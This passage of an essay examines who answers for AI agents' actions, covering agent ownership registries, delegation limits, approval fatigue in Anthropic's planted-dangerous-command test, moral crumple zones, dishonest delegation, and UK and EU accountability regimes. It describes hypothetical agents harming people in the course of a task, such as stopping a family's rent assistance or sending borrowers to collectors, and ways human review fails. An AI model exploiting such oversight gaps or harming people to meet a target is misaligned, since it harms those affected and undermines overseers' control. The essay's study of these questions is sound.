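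It seems best to name the office and keep a dated list of the people who hold it. In the earlier case, the files were merged in March and the payments stopped in November. If the agent's owner left in August, that owner should still answer for whether anyone was checking merges in March. The new owner should answer for what they did after August, including whether they asked about known problems. The new owner takes on the duty to look after the agent but is not culpable for the previous owner's choices.

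When an agent changes owner, the new owner needs the permissions to limit or stop it, and the old owner has to lose theirs. Kurtz and Krawiecka would have organisations update the registry and revoke credentials whenever ownership changes, and work through the backlog of agents that already have no owner.

*Who Can Say No?* adds a safeguard in case everyone forgets to hand an agent over to a new owner. Each agent would have an owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. An annual expiry date could still leave an agent without an owner for most of a year, so an owner's departure should also trigger a review. Stopping an agent suddenly could also harm people, such as families waiting for it to approve rent assistance. The office could avoid both problems by making the departing owner's manager the agent's owner until it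 appoints a successor.

### How many organisations record an owner

Good figures on who is responsible for AI are scarce. When ISACA asked who would be ultimately responsible, 28% of respondents chose the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer. Another 20% did not know. The question was about AI in general rather than AI agents, and respondents were individual professionals, so two people at the same company could give different answers.

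An older survey of UK financial firms is more reassuring, but it covers a sector where senior managers already have personal legal duties. *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, though naming someone for a framework is much easier than naming someone for each agent. Most firms also reported three or more accountable persons or bodies.

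Most figures on agents themselves come from companies with something to sell. *Who Can Say No?* cites a 2026 survey, run for a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved and only one in five had a process for retiring agents. It advises treating these figures as rough. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners, nearly all of whom agreed that organisations need an inventory of their agents and who owns each one. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and their finding shows that practitioners want such an inventory, not that their employers have one.

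None of these surveys measures how many organisations record an owner for each agent. A company could answer ISACA's question confidently even if hundreds of its agents had no specific owner.

### The limit on what a person can delegate

Whoever the organisation names, they should not be able to give an agent more permission than they hold themselves. A caseworker who has no power to stop a household's assistance should not be able to create an agent that stops it for her. The same limit should apply when an agent passes work to a second agent:

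P(second agent) ⊆ P(first agent) ⊆ P(person)

Here P is the set of actions each may take, and ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Without this limit, an agent partway down a chain could gain authority that did not come from any person.

The limit also means that naming one person is sometimes not enough. Suppose the housing agent needs pay records that only the finance department can release and tenancy files that only the housing department can open. If no one person holds both permissions, two people have to grant them, much as two anchors have to accept the change to the ordering system.

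Information can reach the wrong person even when an agent has no more access than its creator. Elsayed and Jones report that agents usually run with the access of the employee who created them. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, described an employee with access to protected health information who creates an agent and lets a colleague use it. The colleague can then use the agent to reach records they could not open themselves.

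A stricter system would let the agent do only what both it and its current user are allowed to do. That would block this route, but it would also disable some useful agents. A tenant who asks when her next payment is due needs an agent that can read a database she can't. In such cases the owner has to decide deliberately what the agent may reveal, and can fairly be held accountable for that decision.

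These rules set a maximum, and most agents need much less. *Who Can Say No?* would give an agent only the permissions that its stated purpose requires. *The Integrator Advantage* adds that an agent in regular use should not work through a shared account or permanently under a human's identity. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of surveyed organisations use shared or generic accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Investigators cannot trace a shared account to a particular person, and an agent using an employee's identity may lead them to someone who was not working at the time.

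### The person on paper and the person staff rely on

An organisation can follow all of this advice and still name someone whom nobody consults. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) describes a hypothetical consumer goods company whose written policy lets a country manager approve discounts of up to 10%. Larger discounts need approval from the regional commercial director, and those above 25% also need approval from finance.

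In the example, the company has just promoted someone to regional director. The previous director has moved to a job with no authority over prices, but sales teams still take difficult requests to them out of habit and trust. The pricing software still lists the previous director, so it would block the new one from approving a discount that the policy allows. Staff approve urgent deals by email and enter them in the system later, so the official record shows events in the wrong order.

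The written threshold is ambiguous because sales staff calculate discounts from the list price, while finance calculates them from the net invoice price. Suppose a product lists at €100 and normally sells for €80 after standard terms. The sales team would treat a further €9 off as a 9% discount, which the country manager can approve. Finance would treat it as an 11.25% discount, which needs the regional director's approval. The company has to decide which price discounts are calculated from before it can say which of them had authority.

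Shariff, an independent researcher, argues that people have long used their own judgment to compensate for such mismatches, but that an agent cannot. A new salesperson soon learns whom to phone, whereas an agent that approves discounts would follow the permissions in the software even if everyone at the company knew they were wrong.

The framework checks an authority relation against five descriptions of an organisation: its social relationships, its business vocabulary, its formal processes, its software and the outside world. A score called the DNA-Coefficient would measure the difference between documented and actual authority. Researchers would estimate it by comparing a year of recorded approvals with emails and sales notes, mapping who communicates with whom, and interviewing staff. Business, technical and governance representatives would each have to confirm the score. Shariff has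 not yet piloted the measure.

Even a reliable score would not settle whom to name. Naming the old director would make someone answer for decisions they have no right to make, while naming the new one might blame someone who never heard about the deal. The company first has to ensure that the sales teams consult the person who has authority, either by restoring the old director's authority or by getting the teams to consult the new one. The housing office could look for the same problem without calculating a coefficient, by asking a few caseworkers whom they would phone about a doubtful match and comparing their answers with the name in the register.

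## Whether the named person is really in control

The caseworker who approved stopping the family's payments had the authority to refuse, and her name is on the decision. But the merged file showed a stranger's income, so she had little chance of deciding differently.

To really control a decision, a person needs relevant information, the competence to interpret it, time to use it, the power to refuse, and protection from punishment for refusing. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) set a similar standard for research that people and AI systems do together. They argue that a person's approval has substance only if that person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate a recommendation. Otherwise, approval may become a formality, and the person may have to answer for outcomes they could not meaningfully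 control. Zheng, Pan and Lan have not tested this design framework.

### What the caseworker would have needed

The caseworker needed something from outside the file, such as a call to the employer or the family. Reading the file more carefully would not have helped her, nor would a second reviewer who read the same file. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove that if two situations leave exactly the same record but call for different verdicts, a monitor that reads only the record cannot get both right. Their example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. Similarly, the merged file looks like the file of a tenant who really earns that much.

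Suppose such a call takes 20 minutes. Calls for the 400 consequential actions a month in the earlier example would take 133 hours, but the office budgeted 40. By allowing six minutes per case, the office had in effect already decided that caseworkers would approve merged files.

Another reason the director may be missing information is that doubts and assumptions can disappear as analysis moves up an organisation, as Hill (2026) describes in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*. For example, a test report might say that the matching works well except where two tenants share a surname and a birth year. An AI summary then mentions "some exceptions", and the director's briefing says only that the matching works well. She accepts a risk she was never shown, even though nobody lied. Hill calls this loss of caveats qualification attrition. It creates what he calls a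 formation-authorisation gap, in which the person who authorises a commitment lacks the grounds needed to justify it. A short briefing does no harm if it keeps the important caveats. Hill presents this as theory and has not measured how often it happens.

Competence can also fade. Li and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation", in which automation gives people less practice but leaves them the hardest cases. A caseworker who joined after the agent was introduced may never have worked out a household's income by hand. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but people still need practice, however good the design is.

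A person may have the power to refuse on paper and still find it hard to use. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed a recruiting director whose team usually followed the AI's recommendation. He said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Crew members at a chain described someone coming in to check that they were following the automated scheduling system. The housing office could make refusing easier by asking caseworkers for the same short justification whether they approve or refuse. It could also promise not to hold good-faith refusals against anyone. Both measures take little effort, though none of these works tests whether they help.

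### Approving by habit

Someone who meets all these conditions may still stop checking carefully, because of automation bias or approval fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Zheng, Pan and Lan point out that showing the reviewer an explanation or a confidence score, which might counter this bias, has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. Approval fatigue sets in when people face request after request and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

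The most detailed recent figures on this come from software development. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request, which replaced individual approvals of those commands with standing permission.

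A 97% approval rate could be sensible, since most commands are safe. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

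The testers worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so a developer whose database was at risk might look more carefully. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The housing office should be concerned about the fall during sessions, because its caseworkers would also see dozens of requests in a row.

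Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for its work. Some rejections are probably about taste, so the figure does not measure how many errors users catch. But it suggests that people pay more attention when an agent asks for approval less often and about larger decisions.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), a conceptual paper about software agents, argues that reviewers with fixed time and attention come to understand less of what they formally approve, and that further automation makes this worse. It recommends a change of this kind, making people responsible for batches of decisions or whole systems. The problem is already large in software, where Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code and engineers approve it. But broader reviews can miss errors in individual cases. A plan to recheck every household's income would look reasonable to almost anyone, and the stranger's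 pay record would not appear in it.

Li and colleagues offer a way to calculate how far apart checks can be. Suppose each step of an agent's work is correct with probability at least *p*, provided the earlier steps were correct. A run of *L* steps is then entirely correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. If an organisation wants that probability to be at least *τ*, the longest run it can allow between checks is:

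L* = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With *p* at 95% and *τ* at 50%, the answer is 13 steps. If the organisation raises *τ* to 90%, the answer is two steps, and a person who has to check every second step will soon tire of it. Li and colleagues would let validated software do routine checks, so people would get fewer requests.

### Planting errors to test a reviewer

An office can test its reviewers much as Anthropic's vendor tested the coders. Suppose a caseworker reviews 1,000 requests, and the office has planted errors in 40 of them. She refuses ten of those 40 and approves all the other requests. Her approval rate is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%, and her catch rate is ten out of 40, or 25%. The table compares her with imaginary colleagues, assuming that the other 960 requests are correct.

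| Reviewer | Requests refused | Planted errors caught | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses ten at random | 10 | 0.4 on average | 99% | 1% on average |
| The caseworker | 10 | 10 | 99% | 25% |
| Makes no mistakes | 40 | 40 | 96% | 100% |
| Refuses everything | 1,000 | 40 | 0% | 100% |

The office can learn very little from the approval rate. It is the same for the caseworker as for someone who refuses at random, and it differs by only four percentage points between a perfect reviewer and one who never reads anything. The catch rate is much more informative, but the office also has to count wrong refusals, because someone who refuses everything would have a perfect catch rate.

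Forty planted errors are too few to measure the caseworker's catch rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%, so the office can conclude little beyond the fact that she misses most errors. Estimating a rate near 25% to within five points would take about 290 planted errors. If the office planted errors in 4% of its 400 monthly requests, it would need two and a half months to plant 40 and about 18 months to plant 290. It could get an answer sooner by pooling the results of all its caseworkers. The pooled rate would measure the review process instead of one person, but the director probably needs to know about the process anyway.

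Approving a planted request to stop someone's payments must not actually stop them. In Anthropic's study, only the text of the request changed, and approving it never ran the dangerous command. The planted errors should also resemble real ones. If the office plants some merged files and every caseworker approves them, it should blame its own design rather than discipline the caseworkers, because the files don't contain the information they would need to refuse.

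### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes such misplaced blame in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. She found that responsibility may fall on a human who had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a human who serves as a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and protects the technology. The caseworker is a likely candidate because she is the last person to touch the decision and the only one the family has met.

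Recent interviews show what the position is like from inside. Lee and colleagues spoke to 16 US workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, for about an hour and a half each at their workplaces. The workers demonstrated the systems they used and described who decided what. The researchers then compared who made each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences. They found AI in three roles:

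- **Assistant.** Clinicians received suggestions from the AI but kept the final decision.
- **Arbiter.** Automated systems approved or denied loans, and bank staff explained the results to customers.
- **Manager.** Systems assigned shifts or made recommendations that workers had to justify not following.

The bank staff come closest to the moral crumple zone. One banker, discussing customers' questions, said that the system makes the decision, "but I'm the person sitting in front of the customer". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could do little except apologise. Two branch managers recalled bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, and the system gave them few ways to take those circumstances into account. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". They use "accountability-authority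 asymmetry" for the general pattern in which workers stay accountable for outcomes after the authority has moved to an AI system.

This is good evidence that the asymmetry exists, but it does not show how common it is. Each role came from a single sector, so the study cannot separate the effect of the role from that of working in a bank or a hospital. The systems mostly recommended, scheduled or judged. Unlike newer agents, they did not plan and carry out long tasks. The interviews also show that bank staff had to explain decisions they did not make, which is a lesser burden than taking the blame for them.

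Having to explain an AI's decisions may also make workers less willing to challenge them. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a multi-year field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Having to explain decisions tended to push employees towards agreeing with the AI if those conversations no longer taught them anything.

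An agent's workflow can also leave nobody responsible. SmarterArticles reports that a conceptual framework in the journal *Digital Society* calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of the workflow. At the housing office, one agent might plan the income check, another fetch pay records and a third match them to tenants, with each treating the previous result as settled. In Elish's concept, by contrast, too much responsibility falls on one person. The two could easily occur together, since a forum that finds nobody responsible for the earlier steps may hold the caseworker who approved the last one responsible. The framework does not test how often this happens.

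Contracts can make the user responsible before anything goes wrong. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) analyses the terms of service of coding agents and finds that they treat whatever the agent does as an extension of the user's intent. Under these terms, users own the output and are responsible for it, however much the agent did on its own.

### Experiments on blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story indicated which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated a human member's responsibility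 on a 100-point scale, sometimes imagining themselves in that position.

| Experiment | Participants | Person rated | Score with AI teammate | Score with human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 |
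| 4, other's view | 601 in both versions | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4, own view | 601 in both versions | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Participants always held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points. The second experiment supports the explanation that people see an AI as less free to choose, so they expect the human to have exercised judgement. The researchers also tested whether the cause was a threat to participants' self-worth or a belief that AI lacks a mind, and found no support for either.

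The effect appeared in all four experiments, but they all used imagined bank loans, and the researchers did not preregister them (commit publicly to their analysis in advance). The experiments also do not test Elish's idea directly, because she describes people who take the blame despite having little control, whereas these participants did not know how much control the human had. The results do suggest that people fill in missing information in a way that counts against the human. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, so this tendency could matter in court.

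The self-ratings also complicate Kiener's suggestion that people can help by taking responsibility, since people may accept more of it simply because their teammate was an AI. A council committee should therefore ask what the owner could see and stop, even if the owner has already apologised.

### Dishonest delegation

The named person is sometimes complicit in an agent's misconduct. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which people instructed machine agents to perform tasks where cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it precisely what to do.

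Agents make this kind of vagueness easy, because users normally give them a goal and let them work out the steps. A housing director who would never write "stop payments on doubtful matches" might tell an agent to cut spending on assistance by 8%, and the agent might find that stopping those payments is the quickest way to do it. If the office names only the caseworker who approves each stop, nobody examines the director's instruction. The office should therefore also name the person who set the goal, keep their exact instruction, and hold them accountable for what it predictably encouraged. It is a weak excuse that the director never told the agent to stop the payments, because the director chose not to say how it should meet the target.

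Köbis and colleagues' main finding concerns what people asked machines to do, so it does not show that naming delegators would make them more honest. Delegation also does not worsen all behaviour. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants behaved about as prosocially towards a language model when someone had delegated the decision to it as when it had taken over at random (0.53 and 0.55 on the study's index, a difference that could easily be chance). But that experiment looked at how people respond to delegation, so it gives little reassurance about a delegator who stands to gain from cheating.

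### The case for naming someone anyway

An organisation might prefer to name nobody, since naming people can turn them into crumple zones, but it could then blame the agent, which cannot answer to a forum. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. Its defence was that the chatbot itself should answer for what it had told him, but the tribunal disagreed, as Li and colleagues recount.

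Many experts share the tribunal's view. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel to respond to the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 72% of the 29 respondents agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to shift responsibility away from themselves. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it might be fine to treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are lower.

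This is expert opinion, not evidence that naming people prevents harm. Someone could also agree with the statement and still doubt that one person should answer for each action. The article accompanying the panel's responses makes two recommendations that are in tension. It advises organisations to name a human accountable for every decision, because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. It also advises them to govern the whole system, so that developers, the deploying company and the people who defined the agent's use share responsibility. SmarterArticles objects that a name is far easier to produce than a working system of shared responsibility, and that a court or newspaper will look for the name first.

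The recommendations conflict less if each person answers only for a decision they controlled. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* suggests that software teams separately record who is responsible for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change and putting it into use. A housing office could do the same. The caseworker would answer for how she used her six minutes and for any error she could have found in the file. Whoever decided that six minutes was enough would answer for errors that she could not have found there.

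This works only if people can turn down the role. An agent owner who cannot switch the agent off, or a caseworker who has no time to call an employer, should be able to say so in writing before anything goes wrong. The director would then have to provide what is missing, remove the agent's power to stop payments, or take responsibility for the risk in her own name.

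## Organisations and their senior officers

Whatever the director decides, the family will probably bring their claim against the city, because an organisation is usually the easiest party to hold to account. The city signed the contract with the supplier, keeps the savings from using the agent, and can afford to repay the family's lost rent. It also outlasts its staff, so the family can demand an answer without first proving which employee was careless.

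When a regulator fines only the organisation, the people who made the decision may lose nothing. Shareholders bear a company's fines, and residents, including the family whose assistance stopped, bear a city's. Some regulators therefore also name individuals, usually senior officers, because they can delay a launch, hire more reviewers or cancel a contract.

### How the UK names senior managers in finance

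The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the most developed example. In 2013 a parliamentary commission reported that senior bankers had been protected by an "accountability firewall" before the financial crisis. They could say they knew nothing of misconduct below them, or that a committee had made the decision. The regime started with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Two regulators enforce it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

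Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime never required senior managers to perform every activity themselves. A head of lending has always been accountable for thousands of loans that junior staff and ordinary software handled, and using an AI agent is no different in that respect.

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an agent to deal with customers who have fallen behind on their loans. The agent can offer a payment plan or pass the debt to a collection agency. The supplier updates the underlying model every week. One Monday, an update changes how the agent assesses irregular income, and the agent starts sending self-employed borrowers to collectors when it should offer them payment plans. Complaints double in the second week, but the bank doesn't stop the agent until the end of the fourth.

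The FCA would start with each senior manager's statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is in charge of. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that the holder of the chief operations function often answers for AI, and that the regulators do not plan a separate function for it. At this bank, the agent falls under both the chief operating officer, who is responsible for technology and suppliers, and the head of lending, who is responsible for how the bank treats borrowers. Leaving AI out of both statements would not protect either manager, because legal responsibility depends on who managed the activity that went wrong, and the head of lending was responsible for collecting debts long before the bank started using the agent.

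Next, the FCA would need to show that the bank had committed a breach. One bad decision might not be enough, but four weeks of them would probably breach the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

To penalise a manager under what the regime calls the duty of responsibility, the regulator then has to prove three things:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
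- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred;
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach occurring or continuing.

Managers would originally have had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament reversed the burden of proof in 2016.

The word "continuing" matters a great deal for a model that changes every week. Perhaps neither manager could have foreseen the faulty update. But the complaints were available by the third week, and a reasonable head of lending would have wanted to know why they had doubled.

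A reasonable chief operating officer would also have checked updates before they reached customers. A yearly review would examine only one version in 52. The bank could instead keep 500 past cases with known right answers and run each new version on them. If an update introduces errors into one decision in 100, the test has a 99% chance of revealing at least one, provided that the old cases resemble the new ones. If it introduces errors into one in 1,000, the chance is only 39%. The bank would therefore have to monitor live decisions too, where a sudden jump in referrals to collectors would be easy to spot.

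Some suppliers may give no notice of updates, or may not let a customer keep the old version while testing the new one. Even if the chief operating officer could not control the updates, she could control whether to accept those terms. If a small bank cannot negotiate better terms, the reasonable step may be to have the agent only make recommendations and let staff decide.

If the regulator proves its case, it can fine the manager, censure her publicly, restrict or suspend her approval, or ban her from the industry. FCA rules forbid the bank to pay the fine for her. The bank faces a separate penalty.

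The closest precedent involves a supplier but no AI. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many could not get into their accounts. The two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a conduct rule that also requires reasonable steps. He had not ensured that TSB properly supervised its main IT supplier or kept reassessing whether the supplier could do the job. A manager who accepts weekly model updates on the supplier's word would be open to much the same criticism.

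The reasonable steps test fits Kiener's distinction between answering for a harm and being blamed for it, because the FCA can punish the head of lending only for what she failed to do. The test is fairer than making one person liable for everything an agent does, but it depends on managers being able to tell which steps are reasonable.

### What the regulators have said about AI

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of the year on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI, according to the law firm Linklaters. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the guidance was to cover how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

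The same month, the FCA opened a review of AI in retail finance, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. It published the result, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), on 6 July. The review drew on submissions from firms and consumer groups and on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. According to Health & Protection, Mills told the press that the existing framework was designed for decisions "made by people, approved by people" and that AI changes this.

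His review sorts uses of AI into five levels by what the human does. In Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, the levels run as follows:

| Level | What the human does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Performs the task | Serves as a tool |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the AI | Plans and acts with the human |
| Consultant | Decides | Recommends |
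| Approver | Authorises actions | Prepares or starts actions |
| Observer | Monitors outcomes | Acts within agreed limits |

TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that the review describes the Senior Managers Regime as robust at the first three levels but identifies a possible accountability gap at the last two. The invented bank's agent is at the last level. The reason for the gap, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), is that opaque decisions and models whose behaviour drifts could make it harder for the regulator to work out who was responsible in practice, and harder for a manager to exercise meaningful control or show that she had.

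Mills nevertheless recommended keeping the regime. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, note that no respondent wanted the accountability model changed, but firms wanted to know how to apply it. According to the review, firms and individuals stay accountable even where parts of a model's behaviour "sit outside their direct control". It is reasonable to require them to explain such behaviour, but blaming them for it would be open to Matthias's objection about control. Much therefore depends on what counts as "reasonable steps", which CMS's *The Mills Review* describes as still an open question.

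The FCA has since published two documents. One, *AI in financial services* (2026), appeared on 19 October and gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). A press notice by Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, sums up the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the paper did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

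The second document, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November and sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, which hardly anyone had disputed. Managers need to know how much testing is enough when a supplier changes the model 52 times a year, and examples help only those whose situation resembles one of them.

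The industry does not agree on how much more guidance it wants. The trade body TheCityUK reports in its submission, *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, that some members favoured non-binding worked examples while others wanted clarification only for clearly evidenced problems. Linklaters warns that firms would in effect have to treat any new AI guidance as rules. Firms can meanwhile settle who is responsible for what, and Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* advises boards to write AI oversight duties into managers' statements of responsibilities. At the invented bank, this would force the chief operating officer and the head of lending to agree on who monitors the updates.

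Managers would probably learn more from an enforcement case than from either document, but so far no published FCA or PRA penalty against a senior manager seems to concern an AI system. In *AI regulation in financial services* (2025), Regulation Tomorrow expected enforcement for breaches of existing duties, including poor oversight by boards and senior managers. Until there is an enforcement case, the chief operating officer cannot know whether her 500 test cases would satisfy the regulator.

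### Four other ways to assign responsibility

Singapore's framework for AI agents, the EU's AI Act, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons each take a different approach. The table compares them with the UK finance regime.

| Design | Who is named | For what | Who can demand an account | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers Regime | The firm and individual senior managers | Breaches in the area each manages | FCA and PRA | Fines for both; bans for individuals |
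| Singapore's framework | Leaders, product teams, security teams and users | Each group's part in running the agent | The organisation itself | None, as it is guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer, which assigns people to oversee the system | Proper use, oversight and monitoring | National authorities | Fines for the deployer, none for the overseers |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | An authorised company | How the vehicle drives itself | The government | Fines, loss of authorisation, some criminal offences |
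| US Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials, commanders and operators | Approving a weapon, or using it | Superiors in the chain of command | None of its own; military law applies |

Singapore's framework divides responsibility by role. IMDA says older assignments of responsibility assumed fixed workflows, which agents do not follow, and that accountability becomes diffuse when many parties each handle one stage. Under the framework, leaders decide what agents are for, product teams design and test them, security teams protect them, and users are responsible for using them properly. IMDA adds that organisations should tell users what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what they are responsible for. It also recommends managing changes carefully, because a small change can have a large effect in a complex system. The advice on accountability includes case studies from companies, including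 the accounting firm PwC, which describe practice but do not test whether it works.

The division gives each group duties that it can perform. But it assigns duties to a product team rather than a named person, and nobody outside the organisation can use the framework to demand an explanation. The housing office could follow the framework and still have no one to send to the council committee.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system's use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public assistance, so the Act would cover the housing agent if the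 city were in the EU.

A deployer that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fine falls on the deployer, it helps protect someone like the caseworker. If she had no authority to refuse, or no training in working out a household's income, that is evidence against the office. The protection is weaker for staff of public bodies, because each member state decides how far to fine those bodies.

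The duties in Article 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as public assistance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

The Automated Vehicles Act goes further in protecting the person nearest to the machine. A company must obtain authorisation for a self-driving vehicle and then answers for how it drives. The company must also keep the vehicle up to the safety standard, including when it sends out software updates. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. The company that answers for the software can therefore change it, unlike the invented bank, which answers for a model that someone else changes.

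The Act could still make a person a crumple zone, blamed for the automated system's failures. The vehicle can signal the person to take over, and once a set period has passed, that person answers for the driving again. Whether this is fair will depend on how much warning people get. The company can face fines and lose its authorisation, and withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime. The government has said it expects the full system to be in force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

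The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, separates approving an autonomous weapon from using it. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve many kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders who authorise a weapon's use, and the people who operate it, must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive requires new testing after changes to a system, including changes that come from machine learning.

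The housing office could use the same separation. Its director approved an agent that can stop payments, while the benefits manager told the agent to recheck every household. But the weapons directive relies on an unusually strong chain of command. It names no outside forum, exempts some systems from the senior review, and lets the deputy secretary waive the review for urgent military need.

### Paperwork, deterrence and fines

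Critics of personal accountability say that it produces paperwork, and the UK's experience partly supports them. *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), a UK government consultation paper, reports that people who gave feedback on the Senior Managers Regime valued direct accountability but also identified unnecessary costs. The government has since confirmed that it and the regulators want to cut the regime's burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability robust. One planned change would shorten the legal deadline for approving a senior manager to two months. The 50% target suggests that much of the paperwork was never essential. However, most of the changes concern appointments and certificates, so they provide little evidence about the burden of making a manager answer for an AI agent.

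Defensive paperwork is a bigger worry with AI agents. The easiest precaution for a nervous senior manager to prove is human approval of every action. She might order her staff to sign off thousands of decisions, which would look diligent on file but lead them to approve by habit. Freshfields reports that the Mills Review questions whether human review can provide meaningful challenge, and does not treat it as a safeguard in itself. A regulator could build on this by giving a manager credit for approvals only if she can show how many deliberately planted errors her reviewers catch.

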